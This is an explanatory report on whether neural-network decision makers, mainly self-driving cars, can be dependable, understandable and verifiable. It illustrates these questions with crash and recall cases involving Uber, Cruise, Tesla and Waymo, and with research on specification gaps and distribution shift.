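# Dependability, perspicuity and verifiability of neural decision makers such as autonomous cars

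## What are neural decision makers, and what is asked of them?

A neural decision maker is a system in which a trained neural network chooses the actions. The most prominent example is the self-driving car, where a network's output determines when the car steers, brakes or changes lane, and a wrong output can kill someone. Computer scientists in Saarbrücken and Dresden, among others, hold that society may ask that such systems work safely and reliably (dependability), that people can understand them (perspicuity), and that claims about them can be checked (verifiability).

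Engineers have long asked much the same of railway signals and aircraft software. But people wrote the rules for those systems and others could read them, whereas a neural network contains no written rules. Researchers and companies disagree about how far today's autonomous cars meet the three demands, and about whether a car with an excellent safety record needs to be understandable or checkable.

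### Networks, training and policies

A neural network is a mathematical function that engineers assemble from many small units, called neurons, in successive layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. With the common choice known as ReLU, a neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and constant b outputs

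max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

which is zero unless the weighted sum is positive. One neuron does very little. Millions of them together can turn a camera image into a list of the pedestrians in it, or a description of the traffic into a steering angle.

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules, such as braking when the gap to the car ahead falls below a set distance. In a neural network, a training program sets the numbers, called weights, that determine the output. Engineers can collect examples, such as images with the pedestrians marked or recordings of competent human drivers, and the program adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs come close to the examples. Another method, reinforcement learning, needs no correct answer for each situation. The network drives in a simulator, and the program shifts the weights towards actions that earn rewards and away from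 those that earn penalties. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, describes using both human driving data and reinforcement learning. Either method produces a very long list of numbers, none of which corresponds to a rule such as "brake for pedestrians". *Towards behaviour based testing to understand the black box of autonomous cars*, by Utesch, Brandies and colleagues, describes the decision logic as arising from training rather than explicit programming.

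A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation. It can be a table with one row per situation, or a network that takes in a description of the traffic and outputs a manoeuvre. Policies are usually studied in a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. A policy π picks the action π(s) in each state. This leaves no choices open, so the process moves from s to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, π(s)), and one can ask how likely the car is to reach its destination without a crash. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) calls a network in this role an "action oracle", which receives the state from the model and returns the action.

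Each action also changes the network's next input. This arrangement, called a closed loop, makes ordinary measures of accuracy misleading. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023), a paper on networks that imitate an expert policy, gives an example from Frozen Lake, a game in which a figure crosses a grid of ice with holes in it. If the network agrees with the expert on every square of a 100-square grid except one, where its action leads into a hole, its accuracy is 99 per cent. But if every route to the goal passes through that square, the figure may never get across.

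### The stages of automated driving

*Lab Conditions for Research on Explainable Automated Decisions* (Baier, Christakis et al., 2020) divides automated driving into three stages. The first is perception, in which the software works out from sensor data what is around the car, for instance that a cyclist is riding near the kerb twenty metres ahead. The second is prediction and risk assessment, in which it estimates how likely the cyclist is to swing out around a parked van and how bad that would be. The third is choosing and controlling the manoeuvre, in which it decides to slow down or move over, plans a path and turns it into steering and braking. The MDP belongs at the start of the third stage, because its probabilities come from the risk assessment.

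When Baier and colleagues wrote, developers were testing networks in all three stages and reporting most of their progress in perception and prediction. A network that only detects cyclists does not choose an action, although its mistakes affect the choice. Networks have since taken on a substantial role in choosing actions. In the architecture Waymo published in December 2025, one network fuses camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data. A second, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle beside a physically clear lane. A third component uses both results to predict what other road users will do and generate candidate paths for the car. Separate software then checks each path.

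End-to-end driving merges the stages. One network, or a chain of networks trained as one, turns sensor data into driving actions or a planned path. Training can then improve everything at once, and engineers need not decide in advance which details of a scene matter. However, a single network may produce no intermediate result, such as a list of detected objects, that a person or another program could inspect.

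The label "end-to-end" covers quite different designs. Waymo's system is end-to-end in the broad sense because the training signal runs through its whole chain of networks, but it keeps explicit objects and road layouts as intermediate outputs. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company rejects the "pure" form, which maps raw pixels directly to steering commands, because people can hardly follow how such a system arrives at its decisions. Waymo's head of onboard software made the same case in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) and said that competitors rely increasingly on single end-to-end systems, though he was describing his own rivals. Tesla is the usual example. According to HackerNoon's *Gran Turismo 2026* (2026), versions 12 to 14 of its Full Self-Driving software replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written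 code with networks that turn camera video into steering and pedal commands. The figure deserves some caution because it comes from a contributor's article, not a technical document from Tesla.

### Driver assistance and driverless operation

The same network can control a car in driver assistance or in driverless operation. In driver assistance, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human driver must watch the road throughout and correct mistakes. In driverless operation, nobody in the car has that duty.

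SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. Assistance that both steers and controls speed is level 2. At level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the human must take over on request. A level 4 car needs no human driver as long as it stays inside its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its makers designed it for. A level 5 car would have no such limits.

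Waymo runs a level 4 service and in August 2026 reported more than 200 million driverless miles. Its operational design domain shrank in November, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned its cars from the state's freeways after they entered work zones. The company then paused freeway rides in all its markets (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). A spokesperson called the restriction temporary (Digital Journal, 2026, *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban*).

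Tesla operates cars both with and without human supervision. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reports that its robotaxis carry passengers without a safety monitor in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, but that a monitor still rides along in the San Francisco Bay Area under California's permitting rules. The service zones cover only parts of these cities and consist mainly of low-speed routes. Private owners of Full Self-Driving must still supervise it. Tesla aims to lift this requirement in the second quarter of 2027, but only inside the robotaxi zones, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026), which relays a report by the news site Electrek.

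Whether driver assistance can develop into driverless operation is disputed. Waymo calls the attempt a "false summit" and argues that a supervising human unconsciously smooths over the situations the system would need to learn from. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, interpreted this as aimed at Tesla, though Waymo did not name it. Tesla has reached driverless operation in six cities by this route, but its robotaxis had covered nearly 2 million unsupervised miles by the end of September 2026, about a hundredth of Waymo's total, which is little evidence to judge by.

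### Where the three demands come from

The wording goes back to a German research centre, the Transregional Collaborative Research Centre 248, "Foundations of Perspicuous Software Systems" (TRR 248), which the German Research Foundation (DFG) has funded since 2019. Saarland University and Technische Universität Dresden lead it together with two computer science research institutes. The centre, which also calls itself the Center for Perspicuous Computing, says it has about 80 researchers. They start from the observation that today's software has no built-in means of explaining or justifying its results. According to the DFG's project page *TRR 248*, they aim for software that people can understand at design time, at run time and at "inspection time", when something has gone wrong. A car would therefore have to be understandable to the engineer before release, to the passenger or remote operator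 during the ride, and to the investigator after a crash.

The 2020 position paper by Baier and colleagues came out of this centre. Its abstract calls for decision-making systems to meet "central societal desiderata regarding dependability, perspicuity, explainability, and robustness", where "desiderata" means things that are wished for. The list was not yet settled, since the paper's introduction has "trust" in place of robustness. Neither version includes verifiability, which appears later among the qualities that the researchers study in networks steering a simulated car around a racetrack. A division into dependability, perspicuity and verifiability therefore simplifies the original by placing explainability under perspicuity and robustness (keeping acceptable behaviour when inputs or conditions differ from those expected) under dependability. Baier and colleagues also do little to argue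 that society is entitled to these qualities. They cite the importance and safety-criticality of driving, then turn to methods.

### Dependability

The standard definition is much older than self-driving cars. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), define dependability as the ability to deliver a service "that can justifiably be trusted". It has five attributes, which translate to a robotaxi roughly as follows:

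- Availability is readiness for correct service: a car comes when someone orders one.
- Reliability is continuity of correct service, so the car does not give up halfway.
- Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment, which includes the pedestrians.
- Integrity means that nobody has improperly altered the system.
- Maintainability is the ability to undergo repairs and modifications, for instance retraining after a mistake.

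These attributes can conflict, and Avižienis and colleagues name availability and safety as an example. A car that pulls over whenever it is uncertain will rarely hit anyone, but it will often be unavailable as a taxi.

The taxonomy also distinguishes faults, errors and failures, which are often confused in everyday language. A fault is the cause, an error is the resulting wrong state inside the system, and a failure is the departure from correct service that the user experiences. Suppose that training has left a network with weights that respond badly to an unusual kind of barrier (the fault). When the car meets one, its internal picture of the road shows an open lane where there is none (the error). If the car drives into that lane, the service has failed. If the car was going to turn off anyway, there is no failure and the error doesn't appear in crash statistics, so a system with a clean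 record can still have many faults. A system can also fail while meeting its specification, the precise statement of what it must or must not do, because the specification may describe the task badly.

Avižienis and colleagues also define dependability as the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable. By this alternate definition, a car driven by a neural network is dependable if it seldom crashes, whether or not anyone knows it. The original definition requires trust in the car to be justified, so people who disagree about what justifies trust (a long record, a proof, an understanding of the mechanism) will disagree about which cars are dependable.

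### Perspicuity

The dictionary defines "perspicuous" as "clearly expressed and easily understood". *Towards Perspicuity Requirements* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2021) introduced "perspicuity" as a technical term covering explainability, transparency, traceability, interpretability, understandability and similar qualities. The paper argues that these form a distinct class of software qualities, alongside established ones, and that there are legal, societal and moral reasons to require them. It also argues that requirements engineering, the discipline of stating what a system must do, should include them for consistency.

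"Perspicuous" is useful as an umbrella term because the words it covers have no agreed boundaries. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) was still proposing definitions in August 2026, including one of interpretability as a system's ability to provide meaning in terms that a human understands. But "perspicuous" on its own does not specify what is clear, or to whom. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) makes the same point about explainability, saying that a system is explainable only with respect to certain aspects of it and certain groups of people. The on-screen message "slowing for cyclist" may be enough for a passenger, but it does not help an engineer who wants to know why the car failed to slow for the previous cyclist.

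### Verifiability

The taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues defines verification as checking whether a system adheres to given properties. Engineers can do this without running the system, by analysing or proving something about it or a model of it, or they can run it and test it, though testing every possible input is generally impractical. Verifiability is the degree to which such checking is possible, by proof or by tests with known error bounds. Avižienis and colleagues use the term "design for verifiability" for building a system so that it is easier to check.

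A system can be verifiable even if nobody has checked it, or if a check has shown that it lacks the desired property. In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) trained several networks on the same data to suggest motorway manoeuvres from 84 numbers describing the car's own speed, the nearest vehicles and the road. The desired property was that a network must never suggest a large leftward speed while another vehicle is on the left. The researchers translated each network into mathematical constraints to compute the highest leftward speed it would ever suggest in that situation. This was below 0.5 metres per second for one network and 2.1 for another. Some networks failed to guarantee the property, but they too were verifiable in this respect.

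The largest network shows that verifiability comes in degrees. The computation ran out of time before it found the maximum suggested speed, but in about three hours it proved a weaker claim, that the speed never exceeds 3 metres per second.

Validation, by contrast, checks the specification itself, or whether one "builds the right system", as Cheng and colleagues put it. A proof that a car always stops at red lights does not help at a junction where a police officer is waving traffic through, unless the specification accounts for officers.

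Cheng and colleagues had arrived at a similar trio three years before the position paper: understandability, correctness and validity. They adapted these from the standards by which authorities certify safety-critical systems. For understandability, developers of ordinary software trace each piece of code back to a requirement. Cheng and colleagues propose linking individual neurons to the features of a scene that activate them, which they managed only in part. For correctness, they propose mathematical analysis where conventional testing reaches its limits. They extend validity to the training data, because the network learns what to do from the examples, which therefore act as an unwritten part of the specification. Developers should make sure, for instance, that the data contain no risky driving. Unlike the Saarbrücken and Dresden group, Cheng and colleagues focus on what a developer must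 show a certifier and say little about passengers or the public.

### Three separate properties

The demands are distinct. Small examples show that a system people can understand may still be unsafe or hard to check.

A braking policy could be written as a table that gives an action for every combination of five quantities, such as the car's speed and the gap ahead. If each quantity is divided into 50 steps, the table has 312.5 million rows. A computer can check every row against a stated rule about braking distance, so the policy is verifiable. Each row is clear, but the policy as a whole is not perspicuous, because a person reading one row per second would need about ten years and would probably still have no idea how the car drives.

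A car could be programmed with the rule "hold 50 kilometres per hour in the middle of the lane, whatever happens". A child can understand this rule, and it is easy to prove that the car never exceeds 50, but the car would drive into anyone crossing in front of it.

A large end-to-end network might drive 100 million miles with very few crashes. It would then be dependable by the alternate definition of Avižienis and colleagues, at least on the roads where it drove those miles. Its engineers may still be unable to explain why it braked at one junction and not at the next. The record also lets people check claims about the car's average crash rate, but not specific claims, such as that it will always stop for a person lying in the road.

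A clear rule is not necessarily verifiable either. Every driver knows what "slow down when a pedestrian seems about to step out" means, but before anyone can prove that a car follows this rule, someone has to define "seems about to" in terms of what the sensors measure.

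## What have crashes and recalls of self-driving cars shown?

Most public evidence on how automated cars fail comes from two US federal agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates individual accidents and issues recommendations that it cannot enforce. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and looks for defects across a whole model or fleet. If a defect is found, the manufacturer must recall the vehicles, which for driving software usually means sending them an update. In several of the best-documented cases, the fault lay at least partly in human-written rules or the company's conduct, and not in a neural network.

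### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test automated driving hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide street in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it.

The software kept a log of each object that its sensors detected, the category it assigned to the object and the path it predicted. Investigators used this log to reconstruct the last seconds in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

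| Seconds before impact | Category assigned to Herzberg | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | none |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane to the left | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between the two paths above | none |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | none |
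| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane to the left | none |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane | plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | emergency, but no braking for one second |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | warning sound, plan to slow gradually |

The car was still travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

The sensors detected the woman in good time, from about 350 feet away, but the software failed to predict where she was going. It predicted an object's path from its category and its earlier positions. For example, it assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, but it assigned no goal to an object in the category "other" and treated it as stationary. Whenever the category changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects,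 several of them apparently standing still. Even the correct category would have helped only partly, because the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only if it continuously classified the person as a pedestrian and measured her movement.

A second design decision concerned emergencies, which Uber defined as situations that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second so that a false alarm could clear or the operator could take over, but it did not alert the operator when the delay began. If braking within those limits could no longer prevent a crash after the delay, the software sounded a warning and slowed the car gradually instead of braking as hard as it could to soften the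 impact.

The delay probably mattered less than the lost tracking, though it drew much of the attention. Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to develop. Immediate braking would have slowed the car by only about 8 mph in the 1.2 seconds that remained.

Volvo's own emergency braking might well have prevented Herzberg's death, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars interfered with each other and the brakes could not rank competing commands. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of her movement, its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and was testing its own product, but when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, restaged the crash with a dummy on a closed course, a standard Volvo either avoided the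 dummy or slowed down a great deal.

The operator was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one the previous autumn. It had also caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule within a year, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked the videos of this operator. They could not determine whether Herzberg had misjudged the car's speed or expected it to brake.

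It is unclear how far a neural network was to blame. The investigators reported which categories the software assigned but not why the classifier changed them, so the instability may or may not have been a learned fault. The other faults were human decisions to discard the earlier positions, ignore mid-block crossings, hold back the brakes and switch off Volvo's system. Uber reversed all four after the crash. According to Uber's own simulation, the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact and prevented the collision.

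The Tempe crash was mainly a failure of dependability, and much of that failure came from a gap in the specification. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to expect people crossing mid-block, but the software's design did not account for them. Perspicuity was poor during the drive, when the operator could not tell that the software had lost track of a pedestrian. It was much better afterwards, because investigators could read the categories the software had assigned and the paths it had predicted, which a single end-to-end network might not have produced.

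### The Cruise car in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph before stopping. She survived with serious injuries.

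Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, examined the car's data and found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car was supposed to clear the road after a minor side impact and stay where it was after a serious frontal one. The software had also lost track of the woman, although her feet and lower legs remained visible to one of the side cameras. Clearing the road is sensible after most small collisions, so the error was in the software's description of the scene, not in the rule. The public record does not establish whether that error came from a trained network or from conventional code. In November 2023 Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after a similar collision.

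The day after the crash, Cruise staff showed a video of it to officials from several agencies, including NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Connection problems interrupted some of the showings, and the staff did not mention the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to NHTSA. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, finding that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety.

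Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It did not find that staff had intended to deceive. But in November 2024, in a case brought by federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a criminal fine of 500,000 dollars. NHTSA had already imposed a civil penalty of 1.5 million dollars. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

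The dragging was a failure of dependability, and it was followed by a failure of verifiability outside the network. The car had recorded enough to show what had happened, but Cruise controlled the recording, and officials could not check the company's account without it.

### Tesla's driver assistance

Responsibility is harder to assign in Tesla's crashes, because a human driver is supposed to watch the road throughout. In March 2018 Walter Huang was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, on a motorway in Mountain View, California. The car steered out of its lane into the paved wedge between the main road and an exit. With no vehicle ahead, the speed control accelerated towards the 75 mph Huang had set, and the car hit a barrier at about 71 mph, killing him. In its 2020 report, the NTSB attributed the steering error to limitations in the software that processed the camera images.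 It also concluded that a game on Huang's phone had probably distracted him and that Autopilot had not monitored his attention effectively. Neural networks typically handle lane-keeping from camera images, so a learned fault is more likely here than in Tempe, but the investigators did not trace the steering error inside the software.

NHTSA reviewed 956 Tesla crashes and in April 2024 reported at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot had apparently played a part. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data to judge what the driver could have seen, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before the impact. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and added warnings to keep drivers attentive, but crashes continued, and NHTSA opened a further investigation into whether the remedy was adequate. Both the finding and the remedy concerned how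 Tesla kept its drivers watching the road, so they provide little evidence about what its networks had learned.

In early 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars to disable a function in test versions of Full Self-Driving that let the car roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 mph if nobody else was near. Rolling through stop signs is illegal, but Tesla had added the function deliberately, so engineers could find it and switch it off. If an end-to-end network learns the same habit from human drivers, there is no such function to switch off, and engineers have to retrain the network or add a separate check. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that Full Self-Driving had run red lights and entered the wrong lanes.

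Lawsuits have brought out evidence that might otherwise have stayed with the manufacturer. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A Tesla on Autopilot drove through a T-junction and killed Naibel Benavides Leon while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. Tesla's share of the damages was about $243 million, and the company said it would appeal. The Washington Post reported that Tesla had told the plaintiffs it did not have key crash data, and that a specialist working for the plaintiffs then recovered the data from the car's computer.

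Two investigations now concern Tesla's robotaxis, but neither is yet evidence about how they drive. Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors* describes an NHTSA review of how Tesla certified that about 1,000 Cybercabs, two-seaters without a steering wheel or pedals, meet federal safety standards. The other investigation began with a petition alleging that the robotaxis exceed speed limits in school zones. It rests on one complaint to the agency, three social-media reports and three video links, according to AutoSpies' *NHTSA Opens Probe For Tesla Robotaxis Speeding And Ignoring School Zones*. NHTSA must decide whether this justifies a full investigation.

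### Waymo and stopped school buses

US traffic law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped, or began to stop, for such buses and then drove past them.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had long had a feature to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature was harmless until a software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as blocking the bus and moved it out of the way.

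Waymo did not discover the problem before the release. The first known case occurred on 22 September, and in October engineers investigated a rise in how often its cars were passing school buses. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated all affected cars to prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over keeping out of the way. It recalled 3,067 of them in December. Waymo counted 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

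Waymo's published design uses learned components for prediction, so the new prediction method may well have been a trained network. The priority feature looks more like a rule, but the NHTSA filing does not identify which parts were learned. If Waymo's account is right, the fault lay in the combination of the two. That account may not explain every case. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025. If any of them occurred before mid-September, the August release probably did not cause them.

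Whether the fix worked is still in dispute. In an email on 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office noted that the Austin school district had documented 19 incidents and asked whether Waymo would stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). A district spokesperson said Waymo had refused (CBS News, *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). The district also reported that five of the incidents had happened in November, after Waymo had announced software changes (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). But the update did not reach every car until 17 November, so some of the cars involved may still have been running the old software. By late January the Austin total had reached 23.

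In one later incident, the immediate error was a person's. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was loading children with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers passed it too. The software had evidently been unable to settle the question from its own sensor data, and its design let a wrong answer override a correct stop. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. It later added an incident from 25 March to the investigation, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin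 school bus*.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the recall was adequate, covering 2,895 cars. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update (Reuters, in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

Despite that statement, the rate of incidents may have fallen after the update. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, while NHTSA had almost a year after the update to collect further cases, so a higher later total doesn't imply a higher rate. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. This isn't conclusive either, since a car can pass a bus without receiving a citation, as happened in the first known case. To judge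 whether the update helped, an outsider would need the number of incidents and the number of encounters with buses, before and after it. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing, notes that NHTSA marked even the total number of incidents as confidential.

A rate would also be only part of the answer, because the law forbids a car to pass a stopped school bus even if it does so less often than other drivers. Waymo says that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week more safely than people do. That may be true, but they have still repeatedly broken a clear rule.

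### Work zones, floodwater and a child in the road

Other Waymo incidents in 2026 involved roads that had changed. In spring, its cars entered closed construction zones at least 13 times in five weeks, according to *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises Safety Concerns*, a summary by the news aggregator HeadTopics that should be treated with some caution. The first incident was in Phoenix in early April, when a car drove past a sign closing a ramp. Waymo restricted freeway driving, but in May its cars entered active construction lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the company expanded a recall to more than 3,000 vehicles. The freeway ban that California imposed in November concerned the same kind of failure. The news accounts do not make clear whether the software failed to recognise the closures or recognised them and still planned a path through.

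In late April, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio approached a flooded stretch of road. Its software identified the water as possibly too deep, and the car slowed down but still drove in. Perception had worked, at least in part, but the choice of action was wrong. Waymo removed flood-prone roads from its service areas while it worked on a technical fix. This reduced the operational design domain, but the decision-making still had to be fixed.

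The most serious of Waymo's school incidents happened on 23 January 2026, when a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near her school in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo car hit her. She had minor injuries. Blad quotes Waymo's statement that the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that according to its peer-reviewed model an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. That comparison appears to assume the same approach speed, but a careful driver might already have been going more slowly beside a double-parked car outside a school. NHTSA is therefore examining how Waymo intended its cars to behave near schools at such times, which concerns the specification as much as the car's reactions.

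### What the cases have in common

The failures happened in situations that were rare relative to the miles driven, but few of these situations were hard to foresee. People cross between junctions, buses stop for children and road crews close lanes every day. Some of the situations were unusual because they combined several factors, such as a pedestrian with a bicycle outside a crosswalk, or a stationary bus that the software had come to treat as a vehicle trying to get past. Engineers can list individual events in advance much more easily than combinations of them.

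Software also spreads a mistake across a whole fleet, whereas a human driver's bad habit stays with that driver. Waymo's August release put the same fault into some 3,000 cars within weeks. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars all over the city stalled at dead traffic lights, and staff had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand, HeadTopics reports. Repairs spread just as fast, and the November update reached every affected car in 12 days. But each update can also introduce a new fault, as the August release did, so evidence about one version of the software may not hold for the next.

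Finally, outsiders depended on the companies to find out why the cars had acted as they did. The best-explained case is Tempe, where Uber gave investigators a detailed, human-readable log. Cruise withheld the most important fact, and the plaintiffs in the Key Largo case had to recover data from the wreck. Even when a company cooperates fully, its public explanation is usually no more detailed than Waymo's "changes to the method for predicting the intended behavior of other agents". This locates the fault in one part of the software, but outsiders still cannot check whether a trained network was responsible or whether the same fault could return in another form.

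## Why are the three properties hard to obtain in neural networks?

Six difficulties make trained networks less dependable than they appear, or harder to understand or check. Larger networks and more data ease some of these difficulties.

### The specification gap

Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of camera pixels, because the definition would have to cover people in raincoats, people in wheelchairs and people half hidden behind a van, in every kind of light. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues explain in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024) that engineers can describe a junction by its lanes, signals and road users, but that the combinations become practically infinite at the level of pixels. Developers therefore give the network examples instead of a definition.

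The training program then minimises a score, called the loss, that only approximates what the developers want. A common loss, cross-entropy, is −ln p for each example, where p is the probability that the network assigned to the correct answer. If the object is a pedestrian and the network gives "pedestrian" 10 per cent and "road" 90 per cent, the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. The loss is the same if the object is a bus and the network gives "bus" 10 per cent and "truck" 90 per cent, although only the first mistake is likely to kill someone. Developers can give dangerous mistakes more weight, but they must then choose the weights, and Abrecht and colleagues warn that such choices can have harmful side effects that testing does not reveal.

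A network can also score well by using a shortcut. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that driving networks can do well on standard benchmarks while ignoring everything except the car's own motion. Most recorded driving is straight ahead, so continuing as before is usually the right answer.

The gap hurts verifiability most, because a proof or a test needs a statement to check the network against, and "recognises pedestrians" is too vague. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) proposes using the test data as the specification. Developers would decide in advance what share of the images should show, for instance, rainy nights, and how accurate the network must be in each condition. In the paper's example, it must recognise 90 per cent of pedestrians on a fine day and 85 per cent on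 a fine night. Testers can measure these figures, but the figures do not specify which pedestrians the network may miss. More data would describe the task in finer detail, but it would still not provide a rule that anyone could check.

### Distribution shift and rare events

Training fits a network to the situations in its data. Distribution shift is a difference between those situations and the ones where the network is used. A new city, a different camera, snow or changes in the world can cause it. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many datasets, so a detector would generally classify their riders as pedestrians. A car might then predict that someone riding at 20 kilometres per hour will move at walking pace.

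A neural network gives an answer even when the input is unlike anything in its training data, and often assigns that answer a high probability. SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023), a German research plan, lists this overconfidence as an unsolved problem.

Even if driving conditions never changed, rare events would make a car less dependable than its ordinary driving suggests, because there are so many kinds of them. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds and each occurs once in 10 million miles. A car will then meet one of them every 1,000 miles on average, but developers who collect a million miles of data will have recorded only about a tenth of the kinds. Rare events also make the car harder to verify, since an error rate measured on test data applies only to situations like those in the data.

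*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measured the effect of unfamiliar situations on learned drivers in a simulator. It used 100 pairs of short routes. The two routes in each pair had the same location and traffic, but the second had one change, such as an animal in place of a crossing pedestrian. On average, the seven drivers tested successfully completed 22.8 per cent fewer of the changed routes than of the familiar ones. Poor perception does not fully explain the drop, because one of the seven, PlanT 2.0, receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, and its success rate still fell from 85 to 58 per cent.

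In the most extreme scenario, a large wall blocked the road, and in four out of five cases it showed a full-size picture of a road. The four best drivers scored zero, after nearly perfect scores on the matching familiar routes. They failed even when the wall had no road on it, and one of them had lidar, which measures the distance to a wall regardless of what is printed on it. These drivers had evidently not learned the general rule that a car cannot drive through a solid object, although the simulation does not measure how often real cars crash.

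Newer models do somewhat better. The vision-language-action model in *BLUE* (2026), which uses camera images and language to choose driving actions, succeeded on 59 per cent of the changed Fail2Drive routes, against 55 per cent for the model it builds on. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) found that models that reason in words before choosing a path handled rare scenes better than ordinary end-to-end models, but their average scores mostly still corresponded to driving at the wrong speed or neglecting an instruction.

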